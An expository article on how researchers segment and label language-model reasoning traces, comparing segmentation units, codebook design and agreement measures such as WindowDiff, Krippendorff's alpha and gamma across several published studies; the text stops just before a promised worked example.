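# Reliability of human and language-model coders in labelling segments of reasoning traces

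## What coding a reasoning trace involves

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes while it works on a problem, before it gives its final answer. The trace can be far longer than the answer. In one example from *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026), the open model Qwen3-32B had to write a function that returns the two closest numbers in a list. It produced 7,430 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or a piece of one) and then a correct 12-line solution of 103 tokens.

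The token count does not show what each part of the trace does, so researchers code the trace. They cut it into segments and give each segment a label, or code, from a fixed list, such as "plan", "verify" or "backtrack". In the Qwen3 example, 2,923 tokens went to revising code, 1,541 to drafting it, 1,496 to choosing a method and 1,175 to understanding the task. Only 84 went to writing out the solution, and 211 to checking it afterwards. These figures depend on how the coder judged each segment, and another coder might have produced different ones.

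### From trace to claim

Huang and colleagues followed the usual procedure to code a larger set of traces from programming tasks. They first divided each trace into segments at blank lines, a step content analysts call unitizing. They then split any segment longer than about 220 tokens at words such as "Now", "Wait" and "Then". Each segment could carry one label.

They then wrote a codebook, which contains the definitions, examples and boundary rules that coders use to choose a label. They developed it by reading 48 traces in four rounds, until no new pattern required another category or a changed rule. This produced a strategy taxonomy, a full list of codes offered as a description of how models reason. Its six codes are sensemaking, diagnosis and localization, strategy formation, verification, revision and repair, and closure. Three people then tried the codebook on 92 new segments, each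 working alone, and tightened the boundary rules where their labels had differed.

For the main sample, two coders independently labelled 3,943 segments from 104 traces, without knowing which traces had led to correct answers. The team measured agreement before any discussion using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance from how often each coder used each label. The two coders disagreed on 1,240 segments. A third coder labelled those independently, and the three then settled each one by discussion, a step known as adjudication.

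The results used only the settled labels. In code-generation traces, strategy formation made up 43.0% of segments and verification 34.3%. In bug-fixing traces, verification made up only 4.8%, while diagnosis and localization made up 46.1%. The team also counted how often each label followed another. In bug fixing, 80% of the moves out of diagnosis led to strategy formation. The team concluded that models mostly choose and check an implementation when they generate code, and mostly locate the fault and plan the repair when they fix bugs.

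That reading of the counts is reasonable, but nearly a third of the labels behind it began as disagreements. Adjudication removes disagreements from the data but leaves the text just as ambiguous. The 4.8% figure illustrates this. The bug-fixing prompts often included a failing test, which Huang and colleagues note tends to appear in the traces as evidence about where the fault lies rather than as a check on a proposed fix. Coders who counted these passages as checks would presumably report more verification.

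### Six sentences, several readings

Suppose a model is looking for a number x, and its trace contains this (invented) passage:

1. So x = 17.
2. Let me check by substituting.
3. 3 times 17 is 51, which matches.
4. Wait, x has to be even.
5. Maybe factoring works better.
6. Factoring gives x = 16.

Sentence 2 is a plan, because it announces the model's next step, and also verification, because that step is a check. Published codebooks disagree on which label to use. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts sentences like "let's verify" under Verify, while *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists phrases that start a check as a type of Planning.

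Sentence 3 is a multiplication, which suggests a code for calculating, but the words "which matches" make it a check. In their guidebook, Li and colleagues use a very similar sentence as the model example of Verify, a double-check whose result "matches the previous result". But they code "Wait, 7/4 times 4 is 7" as Analyze, because they don't count a small piece of arithmetic checked in passing as a separate act of verification. *ReasoningFlow* has no verification code for segments. It codes calculations as Reasoning and records the checking as a labelled link from the claim being tested to the sentence that starts the test.

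So one careful coder labels a third of this passage as verification, and another labels none of it that way. The first records a result followed by two steps of verification, while the second records a result followed by a plan and a calculation. The remaining sentences are also hard to code. Sentence 4 opens with a word of hesitation but states a condition on x, and sentence 5 could be coded as exploring, planning or backtracking, depending on which of those codes the list contains.

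### Where the practice comes from

Psychologists were coding human reasoning long before language models produced reasoning traces. In a think-aloud protocol, a person says whatever comes to mind while working on a task, and researchers segment and code the transcript. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the method its standard form in the 1980s.

Alan Schoenfeld's episode theory of 1985 describes a session of mathematical problem solving as a sequence of episodes in time. According to Li and colleagues, he worked from hundreds of hours of tape of students thinking aloud as they tackled non-routine problems. The original six kinds of episode were Read, Analyze, Plan, Implement, Explore and Verify, and Monitor was added later. Schoenfeld observed that students often failed because they lacked control over their problem solving rather than because they lacked mathematical knowledge. Many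 read the problem and started exploring without analyzing it or making a plan. In this theory, the transitions between episodes matter at least as much as the time spent in each, which helps explain why people who code model traces are so interested in them.

Li and colleagues applied the scheme to traces of the model DeepSeek-R1 solving problems from the SAT, the American college admission test. Their guidebook defines the seven categories for single sentences roughly as follows.

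| Category | What the sentence does | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Repeats the given information or the goal | "The question asks..." |
| Analyze | Recalls a theorem or deduces a relationship, with certainty | "According to..." |
| Plan | Commits to a next step | "Next, we will..." |
| Implement | Carries out the step, usually a calculation | "Substituting x = 2, we get..." |
| Explore | Floats an idea without committing to it | "Maybe we can try..." |
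| Verify | Judges whether a result or method is right | "Let me double-check..." |
| Monitor | Marks a pause or a shift, with little content of its own | "Hmm..." |

The scheme does not fit model traces perfectly, because they spell out steps in much finer detail than people thinking aloud do, and a model may make a plan in the middle of a long verification. Li and colleagues therefore labelled whole paragraphs as well as sentences, so that a sentence labelled Plan could appear in a paragraph labelled Verify. An overlapping team, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), dropped the paragraph level in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* and added an eighth category, Answer, for sentences that state a solution to the problem. They call the resulting framework ThinkARM.

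The concern with agreement also comes from content analysis, the social-science method of sorting texts, such as news reports or speeches, into categories by written rules. Content analysts expect coders to work independently and to publish how well they agreed. Researchers now apply an agreement coefficient named after one content analyst, Klaus Krippendorff, to reasoning traces.

### What researchers use the labels for

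The simplest use of the labels is to measure how frequent each one is. For ThinkARM, Li and colleagues used the language model GPT-5 to label 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote in response to 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Sentences labelled Explore made up between 9% and 14% of the tokens from reasoning models whose full traces were available, and under 3% of those from standard instruction-following models, which answer without a long trace.

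Transitions record how one behaviour leads to another. Alternation between Explore and Monitor was among the patterns that best distinguished reasoning traces from the responses of standard models.

ThinkARM also used its labels to predict whether answers were correct. It fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to 500 traces. The inputs were measures of length, the share of tokens in each episode and the count of every transition. A larger share of Explore was associated with wrong answers (a coefficient of −0.54, the largest in size), while moves from Explore to Monitor were associated with right ones (+0.41). These associations come from one sample of traces and do not show that making a model pause more often would improve its performance.

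Other researchers use labels to name what they find inside a model. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5 sorts segments of traces into eight reasoning operations. The analysis then measures how well a model's activations, the numbers passing through its layers, distinguish those operations, which the middle layers do best. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pipeline in which GPT-5.5 assigns one of six behaviours to each sentence or clause. Every token in the segment inherits that label, and the token labels then train probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal signals. These probes learn the labeller's interpretation of terms such as "reflection", along with its labelling mistakes.

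Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, has also been compared with labels, with a less clear result. Masking attention to an earlier step gives a score for how much a later step depends on it. Lee and colleagues used these scores to try to recover the links they had labelled from the text. The scores did not do significantly better than picking the nearest preceding steps.

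### Reliability, accuracy and validity

People use "good labels" to mean at least three things. Reliability is how consistently independent coders, or one coder on repeated codings, give the same labels. It can be measured without knowing which labels are correct. Accuracy is how closely a coder's labels match reference labels, which are human labels that a study treats as correct (often called a gold set). Validity is how well the labels capture what they are said to capture.

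A coder's accuracy depends on who made the reference labels. Labelling "Let me check by substituting" as verification is correct against a reference built on the guidebook of Li and colleagues, but incorrect against one built on *ReasoningFlow*.

Reliability can be close to perfect while validity is poor. Under a rule that a segment counts as reflection if and only if it opens with "Wait", "Hmm" or "But", two people would hardly ever assign different labels, and neither would two runs of a short script. In the invented trace, this rule catches sentence 4 but misses sentences 2 and 3, where the text goes back over an earlier result. *Routes of Reasoning* revised its codebook during the pilot phase so that opening words alone would not qualify a segment as reflection. Under the final version, 29% of reflection segments contain no marker of doubt, and 13% of execution segments contain one. GPT-5.5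 assigned those labels, so the figures cannot establish what reflection really is, but they show how much a definition by wording differs from a definition by function.

A label can also describe the text correctly and still mislead about the model. Huang and colleagues note of their own results that a segment labelled Verification contains text that checks a candidate solution, which does not show that the model checked anything internally. Two coders with a codebook can support the claim that 34.3% of segments contain checking text, but no amount of agreement between coders can establish that the model spends a third of its reasoning on verification, because they all read the same text.

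### People and models as coders

A coder may be a person or a language model, so a study can compare labels from two people, two models, or a person and a model. Studies sometimes report these comparisons as if they were interchangeable.

Agreement between human coders shows whether people can apply the codebook consistently. It comes first because, if trained people cannot agree on whether a sentence is a plan, a model that matches one of them has matched only that person's preference.

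Agreement between a human and a model indicates whether the model can replace human coders on the remaining traces. Li and colleagues compared four candidate models' labels with human labels on 7,067 sentences before using GPT-5 to label the full ThinkARM corpus. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* checked model labels on only 84 spans, against the label that at least two human annotators had chosen for each.

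Agreement between models shows whether the results depend on which model did the labelling. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), which codes records of models acting as software agents, reports this test alongside the two comparisons that involve people. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied one codebook without communicating, and all three gave the same detailed label to 330 of 523 matched spans. High agreement suggests that the choice of model matters little, but it is weak evidence that the labels are right. For example, three models that all treat "Wait" as a sign of reflection will agree on the same wrong labels.

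Some published figures that look like human–model agreement measure how often a human reviewer changed the model's labels. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a study of models that infer young people's mental health from social-media conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the sentences of 164 reasoning traces, and a human annotator then checked every label and corrected it where necessary. Kappa between the labels before and after correction was .91. The paper rightly gives this figure a separate name, "workflow concordance", because the annotator had already seen the model's labels. An annotator working from the unlabelled text might have disagreed with the model more often.

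## Dividing a long trace into segments

Coders can compare labels only if they have labelled the same stretches of text, so someone has to divide the trace first. Researchers choose among five kinds of unit. A clause is a part of a sentence with its own verb, such as "but I should double-check". A sentence normally ends at a full stop, although traces also contain equations, headings and list items that have none. A paragraph is the text between two blank lines. A fixed-length unit is a set number of words or tokens, regardless of content. A free span is any stretch that a coder marks because it serves a single function, from a few words to a whole page.

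### One passage in three units

The invented passage about x shows how much the choice of unit matters. In full, it reads: "So x = 17. Let me check by substituting. 3 times 17 is 51, which matches. Wait, x has to be even. Maybe factoring works better. Factoring gives x = 16." The example assumes that the coder follows Li and colleagues' guidebook and counts both the announcement of a check and its result as Verify.

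If each sentence is a segment, two of the six segments are Verify. If the coder also splits sentences whose clauses serve different functions, "3 times 17 is 51" is separated from "which matches" and labelled Implement, leaving two Verify segments out of seven. If the coder instead uses paragraphs, and the model left a blank line before "Wait", there are two segments. The first is mostly a check, so all of it is labelled Verify, including "So x = 17", and the second is labelled Explore.

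| Unit | Segments | Verify segments | Share of segments | Share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause, where clauses do different work | 7 | 2 | 29% | 23% |
| Sentence | 6 | 2 | 33% | 39% |
| Paragraph | 2 | 1 | 50% | 52% |

The last column counts each number and symbol as a word. Some studies, such as ThinkARM, report shares of tokens rather than segments, so that a two-word segment does not weigh as much as a long one. That is sensible, but the shares still depend on the unit. In this passage the spread is wider by words than by segments.

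The choice between sentences and clauses also changes the transitions. When divided into sentences, the passage enters Verify once and stays there for two segments, but when divided into clauses, it enters Verify, leaves for a calculation and comes back. Huang and colleagues merge neighbouring segments that share a label before they count transitions, so a long check cut into three pieces counts as one. Merging would not remove the difference here, because the division into clauses puts the calculation between the two halves of the check.

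Dividing a trace into fixed-length units can split a single calculation. A cut after every ten words, for example, could leave "3" in one segment and put "times 17 is 51" in the next. Length works better as an upper limit on segments produced by another rule.

The choice of unit greatly changes the amount of data a real trace yields. The 38 responses that Li and colleagues coded by hand contain 915 paragraphs or 3,087 sentences. The unit also affects which behaviours are visible, because a short check in the middle of a derivation will often be lost if the whole paragraph gets one label. With units no longer than a sentence, *ReasoningFlow* found an average of 19.1 local verifications per trace, which are checks of a step in the middle of the work, and 6.1 checks of a finished answer. A language model assigned those labels, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

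### How published rules make the cuts

Li and colleagues labelled the traces at both levels. Their coders first gave each paragraph one of three labels: General for work on the problem itself, Explore for a detour, and Verify for checking a solution. They then labelled the sentences, using the seven finer categories. This deals with what the paper calls "Plan during Verify". In the invented passage, a coder who thinks "Let me check by substituting" is a plan can label the paragraph Verify and the sentence Plan. The method requires a second round of labelling, and anyone who reports "the share of verification" has to say which level it comes from.

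A study can also use small units but label each one by its context. According to Lee and colleagues, *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) labels every sentence within a check of the whole solution as self-checking, whereas *ReasoningFlow* labels each sentence by what it does on its own. A multiplication inside such a check is therefore self-checking in *Thought Anchors* and reasoning in *ReasoningFlow*. Both schemes use roughly sentence-sized units, so two studies that "code sentences" may still report percentages that can't be compared.

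Paragraph rules depend on how a model formats its output, which varies between models, although they look the most objective because a script can find blank lines. Blank lines can also split a series of equations that belongs together. To avoid this, *ReasoningFlow*, which starts its automatic segmentation with paragraphs, accepts a blank line as a boundary only if the text before it ends with a period and the text after it begins with a capital letter. Huang and colleagues accept every blank line, and add their cuts at "Now", "Wait" and "Then" only above about 220 tokens.

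Below the sentence, the rules need much more judgment. *ReasoningFlow* normally treats a sentence as one segment but divides it when two clauses have distinct roles. The paper's example is "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check", where the first half gives a result and the second half plans a check. The instructions that Lee and colleagues wrote for language models list further cases:

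- Split a result from the model's opinion of it, as in "The final answer for this question is 5," and "which seems plausible to me."
- Split an assumption from its consequence, and a plan from its execution after a colon, unless the plan is a single word.
- Split a general fact from the reasoning that uses it, but only if the fact does not depend on earlier steps.
- Do not split off a transition word such as "Wait".
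- Do not split a sentence in which the premise follows the conclusion.

Under the last rule, "Since light travels at this speed, the energy is about 1.5 million joules" becomes two segments, but "The energy is about 1.5 million joules, since light travels at this speed" stays as one, even though both contain the same fact and inference. A model that usually puts its reasons first will therefore produce more segments, and more segments labelled as facts, than one that puts them last.

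### Cuts that depend on the codes

A rule about clauses with "distinct roles" can't work until someone has decided which roles exist. In a June 2025 preview of the framework, Lee and colleagues said that they separated clauses that might receive different labels. For example, they cut a chemistry sentence at the comma because the first part, which considers "1-butene or other isomers", is Planning and the second, which settles on another product, is Reasoning. If the taxonomy had one code for both, they would have had no reason to cut the sentence.

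A change in the codebook can change the number of segments as well as their labels. The later version of *ReasoningFlow* moved statements containing reasoning about an earlier step from the Reasoning category to Reflection. A sentence containing a deduction followed by reasoning about whether to trust it might therefore have been one segment before the change and two after it.

Cutting at "Now", "Wait" and "Then" creates the same dependence, but less visibly, because the rule mentions no codes and a script can apply it without understanding the text. Coders also use "Wait" as one of the main signs of checking and revising. Suppose a paragraph has 200 tokens on choosing a method and 100 on testing it with an empty list. If the test opens with "Wait, what if the list is empty?", the script cuts there, and a coder records one segment of strategy formation and one of verification. If the test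 opens with "An empty list would return nothing", and no other opener occurs, the paragraph stays whole. Since each segment can have only one label, the coder records strategy formation, and the test is not counted.

Splitting traces at words like "Wait" matters most when a study compares models. A model that writes "Wait" before every check will seem to verify more than one that makes the same checks without the word. Coders may still agree perfectly, because the error occurs before they see the text. This would be a greater concern in a study that split at every "Wait". The effect is probably modest for Huang and colleagues, who apply the rule only to long segments and mainly compare two kinds of task, with the same four models in each.

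### Letting a language model divide the trace

Judging clauses by hand is slow, and the automatic part of *ReasoningFlow* covers 1,260 traces with 247,700 segments. Lee and colleagues therefore used a language model. When it received a whole trace at once, the segments it returned did not always match the original text, often because it had changed spaces or mathematical notation. Some segments were also far too long, at more than 10,000 characters.

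Their solution has three steps. A script first cuts the trace into paragraphs, using the rule about periods and capital letters. The language model then divides each paragraph according to the list of cases above. If the model's output differs from the original, a program looks for the alignment that preserves as much of the text as possible in the right order. This last step guards against the model rewriting the trace while dividing it, an error that is easy to overlook.

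Lee and colleagues also compared the model's boundaries with human ones. In 95.6% of the mismatches, one side divided a stretch that the other left whole. The model made the finer division in 64.2% of these cases. The model therefore tends to divide traces more than people do, and this error does not average out over a large set of traces.

The paper concludes that the mismatches have little effect on the overall structure, and gives an example in which the graph of links between steps keeps its shape. That is plausible for the graph, since splitting one node into two connected nodes leaves the rest unchanged. The effect on frequencies could be larger. If the model regularly separates "which seems plausible" from the result before it, Reflection gains a segment every time. The paper gives the types of mismatch but not how many boundaries matched, so a reader can't tell whether mismatches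 were rare or common.

### ReasonOps and cutting at common openings

In *ReasonOps*, a separate project despite the similar name, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) use no human coders and no codebook written in advance. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 models on eight benchmarks. The first three words of a sentence count as a "pivot" if they open sentences in at least 100 traces and on at least three benchmarks, and if all three words are among the 2,000 most common in the collection. These conditions keep "let me check" and exclude phrases specific to a subject, like "the double bond". A new span starts at each sentence that opens with a pivot and continues until the next such sentence.

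The codes come from the same phrases. An embedding model turned the 5,464 accepted pivots into numbers that represent their meaning, and a clustering algorithm sorted the pivots into seven groups. A language model then named and described the groups: Initiating, Qualifying, Grounding, Inferring, Hypothesizing, Backtracking and Constraining. A program can code a new trace just by looking up the opening of each span in a list.

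This method is unsupervised in that it learns without labelled examples, but Lee, Queen and Zou used labels from a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose the number of codes. They tried six to eleven and kept seven, which gave the highest agreement with the judge (a kappa of 0.69, against 0.56 to 0.65 for the others).

The program has the advantage of always producing the same boundaries and labels from the same text, but it bases both on only three words. In the invented passage, "Let me check" would open an Initiating span. The next sentence starts with a number rather than a common opening, so it would presumably join that span. Because the seven codes do not include verification, the whole check would count as the start of something new.

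A trace that the paper prints in full has similar oddities. In it, the model is looking for the integer roots of a polynomial. "Wait, but let me double-check my calculations" is labelled Backtracking, and the check that follows is labelled Grounding. The sentence "Therefore, the possible integer roots are the factors of −14" is labelled Hypothesizing, although most people would probably call it an inference.

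To test the codes, the team asked three language models to assign one of the seven operators to each of 350 spans. The models chose the same operator as the program in 70% to 76% of cases, compared with 14% expected by chance. But the instructions listed the 12 most typical openings of each operator, and every span starts with an opening of this kind, so a model could often agree with the program just by matching words. The test also took the spans as given, so it doesn't show whether they begin and end in sensible places.

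*ReasonOps* concludes that backtracking is a brief interruption because Backtracking nearly always lasts for a single span, but the segmentation rule alone makes this likely. A Backtracking span ends as soon as a sentence with any other common opening appears, and two such spans in a row require two openings of the "Wait" type. A model could write "Wait", rework its whole solution over the next 40 sentences, and still produce only one Backtracking span.

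A separate test in the paper is better evidence. In traces on graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the longer stretch from each Backtracking span to just before the next one. It labelled 85.4% of the 1,294 stretches as local re-checks of a single calculation or claim, and only 1.6% as changes of strategy. The result depends on one model's classifications, but the length of the unit does not predetermine it.

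*ReasonOps* also can't split a sentence, which Lee, Queen and Zou list as a limitation. The sentence "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" would get at most one label, based on its first three words.

### Measuring agreement on boundaries

When two people divide a text independently, the share of possible cut points at which they made the same choice is a poor measure of their agreement, because most of those points have no cut. Suppose a trace has 18 sentences, with 17 gaps between them. One coder cuts after sentences 6 and 12, the other after 6 and 9. They agree on 15 of 17 gaps, or 88%, although they share only one of their two cuts. The figure would be the same if the second coder had cut after sentence 13 instead of 9, even though 13 is much closer to the first coder's cut after 12.

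Pevzner and Hearst proposed WindowDiff in 2002 to take such near misses into account. It slides a window along the text and checks whether both coders made the same number of cuts inside it:

WindowDiff = windows with different numbers of cuts ÷ (N − k)

Here N is the number of sentences, and k, the width of the window, is usually half the average segment length in the reference segmentation. A score of 0 means the segmentations don't differ in any window. In the example, the first coder's segments average six sentences, so k is 3, each window covers three gaps, and there are 15 windows. Moving a cut from 12 to 13 creates a difference in two windows, while moving it from 12 to 9 creates a difference in six.

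Fournier's boundary similarity, from 2013, compares the cuts directly. In a simplified form for one type of boundary, it is:

B = 1 − (a + w × t) ÷ (a + t + m)

where m is the number of cuts that both coders made in the same place, t the number of near misses, a the number of cuts that only one coder made, and w the penalty for a near miss. A score of 1 means identical cuts. With w set at one half for illustration, the two measures give these results when the first coder cuts after 6 and 12:

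| Second coder's cuts | Same choice at a gap | WindowDiff | Boundary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 and 13 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| After 6 only | 94% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| After 6 and 9 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Simple agreement gives a higher score to the coder who left out a cut altogether. WindowDiff and boundary similarity give a higher score to the near miss, which seems right for reasoning traces, where a remark like "Okay, good" can end one step or begin the next. WindowDiff treats one segmentation as the reference, so it suits comparing a program with a human standard, whereas boundary similarity treats both coders alike. Neither score by itself corrects for chance agreement.

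Krippendorff's alpha for unitizing, introduced in 1995, corrects for chance agreement. It applies when coders mark free spans and may leave text between them unmarked. In its original form, the disagreement between two overlapping spans is the square of the distance between their starts plus the square of the distance between their ends. A span with no counterpart adds the square of its own length. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected if the spans fell at random.

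Suppose coder A marks sentences 2 and 3 of the invented passage (words 5 to 16) as Verify. Coder B also includes "Wait, x has to be even" and marks words 5 to 22. The two segments start at the same word but end six words apart, so the disagreement is six squared, or 36. If B had marked nothing, A's 12-word segment would have given a disagreement of 12 squared, or 144. If random placement gave an average disagreement of 90 (an invented figure), alpha for A and B would be 1 − 36/90 = 0.60.

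Gamma, which Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier introduced in 2015, scores position and label together. It first matches A's spans to B's using the pairing with the lowest total penalty. In the usual version, the position penalty for a pair is the distance between the starts plus the distance between the ends, divided by the combined length of the two spans, then squared. Different labels add a penalty, commonly up to 1, and so does each span without a partner. Gamma compares the average penalty per span with the penalty for randomized versions of the coders' own work.

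Take the same two coders, and let each divide the whole passage into three labelled spans:

| | Implement | Verify | Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A | sentence 1 | sentences 2–3 | sentences 4–6 |
| Coder B | sentence 1 | sentences 2–4 | sentences 5–6 |
| Position cost | 0 | (6/30)² = 0.04 | (6/24)² = 0.06 |

The average dissimilarity is about 0.03. If the randomized versions averaged 0.5, gamma would be 1 − 0.03/0.5, or about 0.93. Suppose B had instead called the middle span Plan. Its dissimilarity would rise from 0.04 to 1.04 and the average to 0.37, so with the same random figure gamma would fall to about 0.27. Changing a label therefore lowers gamma much more here than moving a boundary by one sentence. The size of that difference depends on the weights chosen for position and label, so a study that reports gamma should also report those weights.

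### When coders receive the segments ready-made

These measures require coders to divide the traces themselves, which the coders in *ReasoningFlow* did not do. One author divided the 31 traces by hand, and two coders then labelled each trace using that division. Their high agreement, an alpha of 0.89, therefore applies to the segment labels and not to the boundaries.

Fixing the segments before labelling makes sense because the usual coefficients for labels need both coders to judge the same items. Researchers who analyse the structure of ordinary texts also commonly fix the segments before comparing labels. Some disagreements about boundaries still show up as disagreements about labels. If coders A and B had labelled ready-made sentences, their dispute over where the check ends would have become a dispute over the label of "Wait, x has to be even", and the label coefficient would have included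 it.

Fixed segments do hide disagreement about whether to split a segment further. This is a serious omission in *ReasoningFlow*, because deciding which sentences to split is the difficult part of its segmentation. The author's cuts may also have helped the coders. A coder who receives "Therefore, x should be 17," and "but I should double-check" as separate items can see that the author found two different functions there. Part of the interpretation is already done, which probably raises agreement on the labels.

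Leaving a sentence whole can also lead coders to disagree about its label. One such sentence contained both the observation that Z is a midpoint and a proposal to use the midpoint formula to locate X. One coder labelled it Reasoning and the other Planning. It arguably contained some of each, but the coders could give the segment only one label.

The paper's later checks also keep the boundaries fixed. Lee and colleagues compared language models with human coders on the author's segmentation, and the person who reviewed 30 of the automatically coded traces was told not to change the segments. But the findings from the 1,260 traces rest on segments made by a language model, which are often finer than human ones. The agreement between the human coders therefore applies to a segmentation that the main dataset does not use.

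Lee and colleagues do not report a boundary coefficient, either between people or between people and the model. None of the other projects described here reports one for human coders who divided the same reasoning traces independently. *ReasonOps* and Huang and colleagues do not need one, because a fixed rule makes the same cuts every time, but whether those cuts suit the codes is an open question. A coefficient would be informative for clauses and free spans, and obtaining one would take little work, since two people could separately divide a few dozen traces before anyone assigned a label. Until someone publishes such a comparison, agreement figures for these units depend on divisions of unknown reliability.

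## Writing a codebook that two coders can apply

Coders given the same segments will still label them differently if they understand "verify" differently. To prevent this, a codebook should be detailed enough that someone who didn't help write it makes the same choices as the people who did. The first step is to list the codes, which researchers have taken from an existing theory, developed by reading traces, or asked a language model to propose.

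### Where the codes come from

Li and colleagues took their codes from theory. They considered several accounts of mathematical problem solving, including George Pólya's four phases from 1945: understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying it out and looking back. Pólya's phases work poorly as labels for single sentences because he meant them as advice for students and each covers many different actions. Schoenfeld's episodes came from close analysis of recorded sessions, which is more like coding a trace, so the team drafted a guidebook from his theory. Two members then tried the draft on five responses each, and the team refined the definitions to address the ambiguities they found.

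Taking codes from an existing theory lets researchers compare models with students whom others have coded in the same way, but the codes may not match what models do. Schoenfeld's list, for instance, has no code for locating or explaining a fault, the most common behaviour in the bug-fixing traces of Huang and colleagues. Coders using his list would probably have split those segments between Analyze and Explore, and the behaviour would not have appeared in the results.

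Huang and colleagues found that category because they began with open coding, in which coders name what each segment does without a prepared list. Each of their four rounds used 12 traces from one model on one kind of task, with equal numbers of short, medium and long traces. Half of the traces had led to correct solutions. Three people coded the first round, and two of them revised the list over the next three, working through 2,290 segments in all. They moved from code generation to bug fixing after the second round, so they tested the list on a new task before finalising it.

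Open coding produces a list of labels that closely fits the traces being coded, so researchers cannot directly compare labels from different tasks, such as "strategy formation" in Python tasks and "plan" in SAT problems. The people who wrote the list also judge whether it is complete, and they may have stopped noticing what it leaves out.

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, gave the job to a language model. Their method, LOT (short for LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy), works in a loop:

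1. Llama 3.3 70B reads two traces that different models wrote for the same question, and names traits that distinguish them. The models have code names such as "Omelet", so that Llama cannot fall back on what it knows about them.
2. Llama looks for those traits in other traces.
3. A logistic regression learns to predict from the traits which model wrote a trace.
4. When the prediction fails on a new pair, Llama learns the right answer and proposes further traits. The loop then repeats until 20 rounds in a row have left the list unchanged, or until it reaches a set limit.

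Across 12 open models, the resulting lists correctly identified which of two models wrote a trace 80% to 100% of the time when the two differed clearly in size, origin or specialism. The lists also contained behaviours that few researchers would have thought to include. For example, Seed-Coder-8B, which was trained to reason on programming tasks, wrote a Python function to solve 20% of the mathematics questions. A coder using Schoenfeld's codes would have labelled this simply as Implement.

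However, LOT identifies only differences between models. If two models check their work equally often, "verify" doesn't distinguish them and need not be on the list. Chen and colleagues also note that when two models differ in several ways, the search may stop after finding any few of those differences. A LOT list can therefore help show how two models differ, but it is a poor basis for describing how either of them reasons.

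A successful prediction also does not show that the labels mean what their names suggest. If Llama attached "circular reasoning" to any very long trace, the trait would still help to identify a model that writes long traces. The lists do seem fairly repeatable. Five runs on one pair of models produced 93 traits, which fell into 17 themes, and most themes appeared in at least four runs. But all five runs used Llama, so any mistake peculiar to Llama could have recurred in each.

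In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) studied which reasoning behaviours precede stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions about social groups. They read a small set of traces themselves, had Claude Opus 4 summarize recurring behaviours in 40 traces, and used the summaries to refine their list of behaviours. The summaries can catch some behaviours that human readers miss, and people still decide what counts as a code.

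### What an entry contains

The main part of a codebook entry is its definition, which should describe what a segment does rather than the words it uses. Typical phrases can help a coder, but they rarely belong to only one code. Li and colleagues' guidebook, for example, lists "Therefore" as a sign of Analyze, Implement and Verify.

Examples show what a definition means in practice, and the most useful ones are near misses. Chen and colleagues ask Llama for a name, a definition and an example for each trait, but not a counterexample. Li and colleagues list sentences that are easily misunderstood. For instance, "Let me parse that information first" looks like a plan, but they code it as Monitor because the solver is pausing to understand the problem rather than outlining a course of action.

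The examples also have to agree with the definitions. Li and colleagues define Analyze as involving no concrete calculation and assign substituting values to Implement. Yet they give a sentence that computes a slope from two points as an example of Analyze, on the grounds that it does not carry out a planned procedure with several steps. Two coders can therefore both follow the guidebook and still label such a sentence differently, because the definition supports Implement and the example supports Analyze.

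A boundary rule separates two codes that coders tend to confuse. Lee and colleagues have a good one for Reflection, their code for opinions about earlier steps. A segment can be Reflection only if the solution is still logically complete without it. "This is confusing" passes that test. If a later step uses the fact in "Wait, hydrochloric acid is a strong acid", that segment fails, even though "Wait" makes it sound like Reflection.

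A precedence rule decides which code applies when two fit. In the same scheme, a statement of general knowledge is a Fact unless the trace has already given it, which makes it a Restatement, or unless it uses values from earlier steps, which makes it Reasoning. A codebook can also settle such cases by position. *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Shahariar, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) allows the code for setting up the problem only at the start of a trace and the code for a final conclusion only at the end. This removes a source of disagreement, but it also means that coders cannot record a model setting up the problem again partway through.

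A residual category holds segments that fit no other category. Shahariar and colleagues have one for unforeseen strategies, and Chen and colleagues let Llama mark a sentence as "Not in Taxonomy". Huang and colleagues have none, so their coders had to put every segment into one of six categories. Their finding that the main sample needed no seventh category therefore depends on the coders noticing poor fits while they settled disagreements. If both coders put a segment into the same wrong category, it would not have come up for discussion.

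A codebook works best with a separate label for segments that fit no other code well. Li and colleagues use Monitor for pauses and shifts, but also for comments that don't fit well elsewhere. A high share of Monitor labels could mean that a model's traces contain many pauses and shifts or that the other codes suit them badly.

### An entry for "verify"

The illustrative entry below combines these parts. It assumes that each sentence is a segment and that the other codes come from Li and colleagues.

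| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Definition | The segment tests whether a result, step or method already in the trace is correct, or gives the outcome of such a test. |
| Examples | "Putting 17 back in gives 51, as required." "That can't be right, because a length can't be negative." |
| Counterexamples | "Hmm, wait" (tests nothing). "3 times 17 is 51" on the way to a first answer (there is no earlier result to test). |
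| Boundary with Plan | An announcement such as "Let me check" is Plan if the segment contains no part of the check itself. |
| Boundary with Monitor | A doubt is Verify if it gives a reason why an earlier result may be wrong, even without a verdict. |
| Precedence | If the segment also calculates, choose Verify over Implement. |
| Context | Read everything before the segment, and the segment after it. |
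| Residual | If no code fits, choose Other and write down why. |

Applied to the invented passage about x, it gives these labels:

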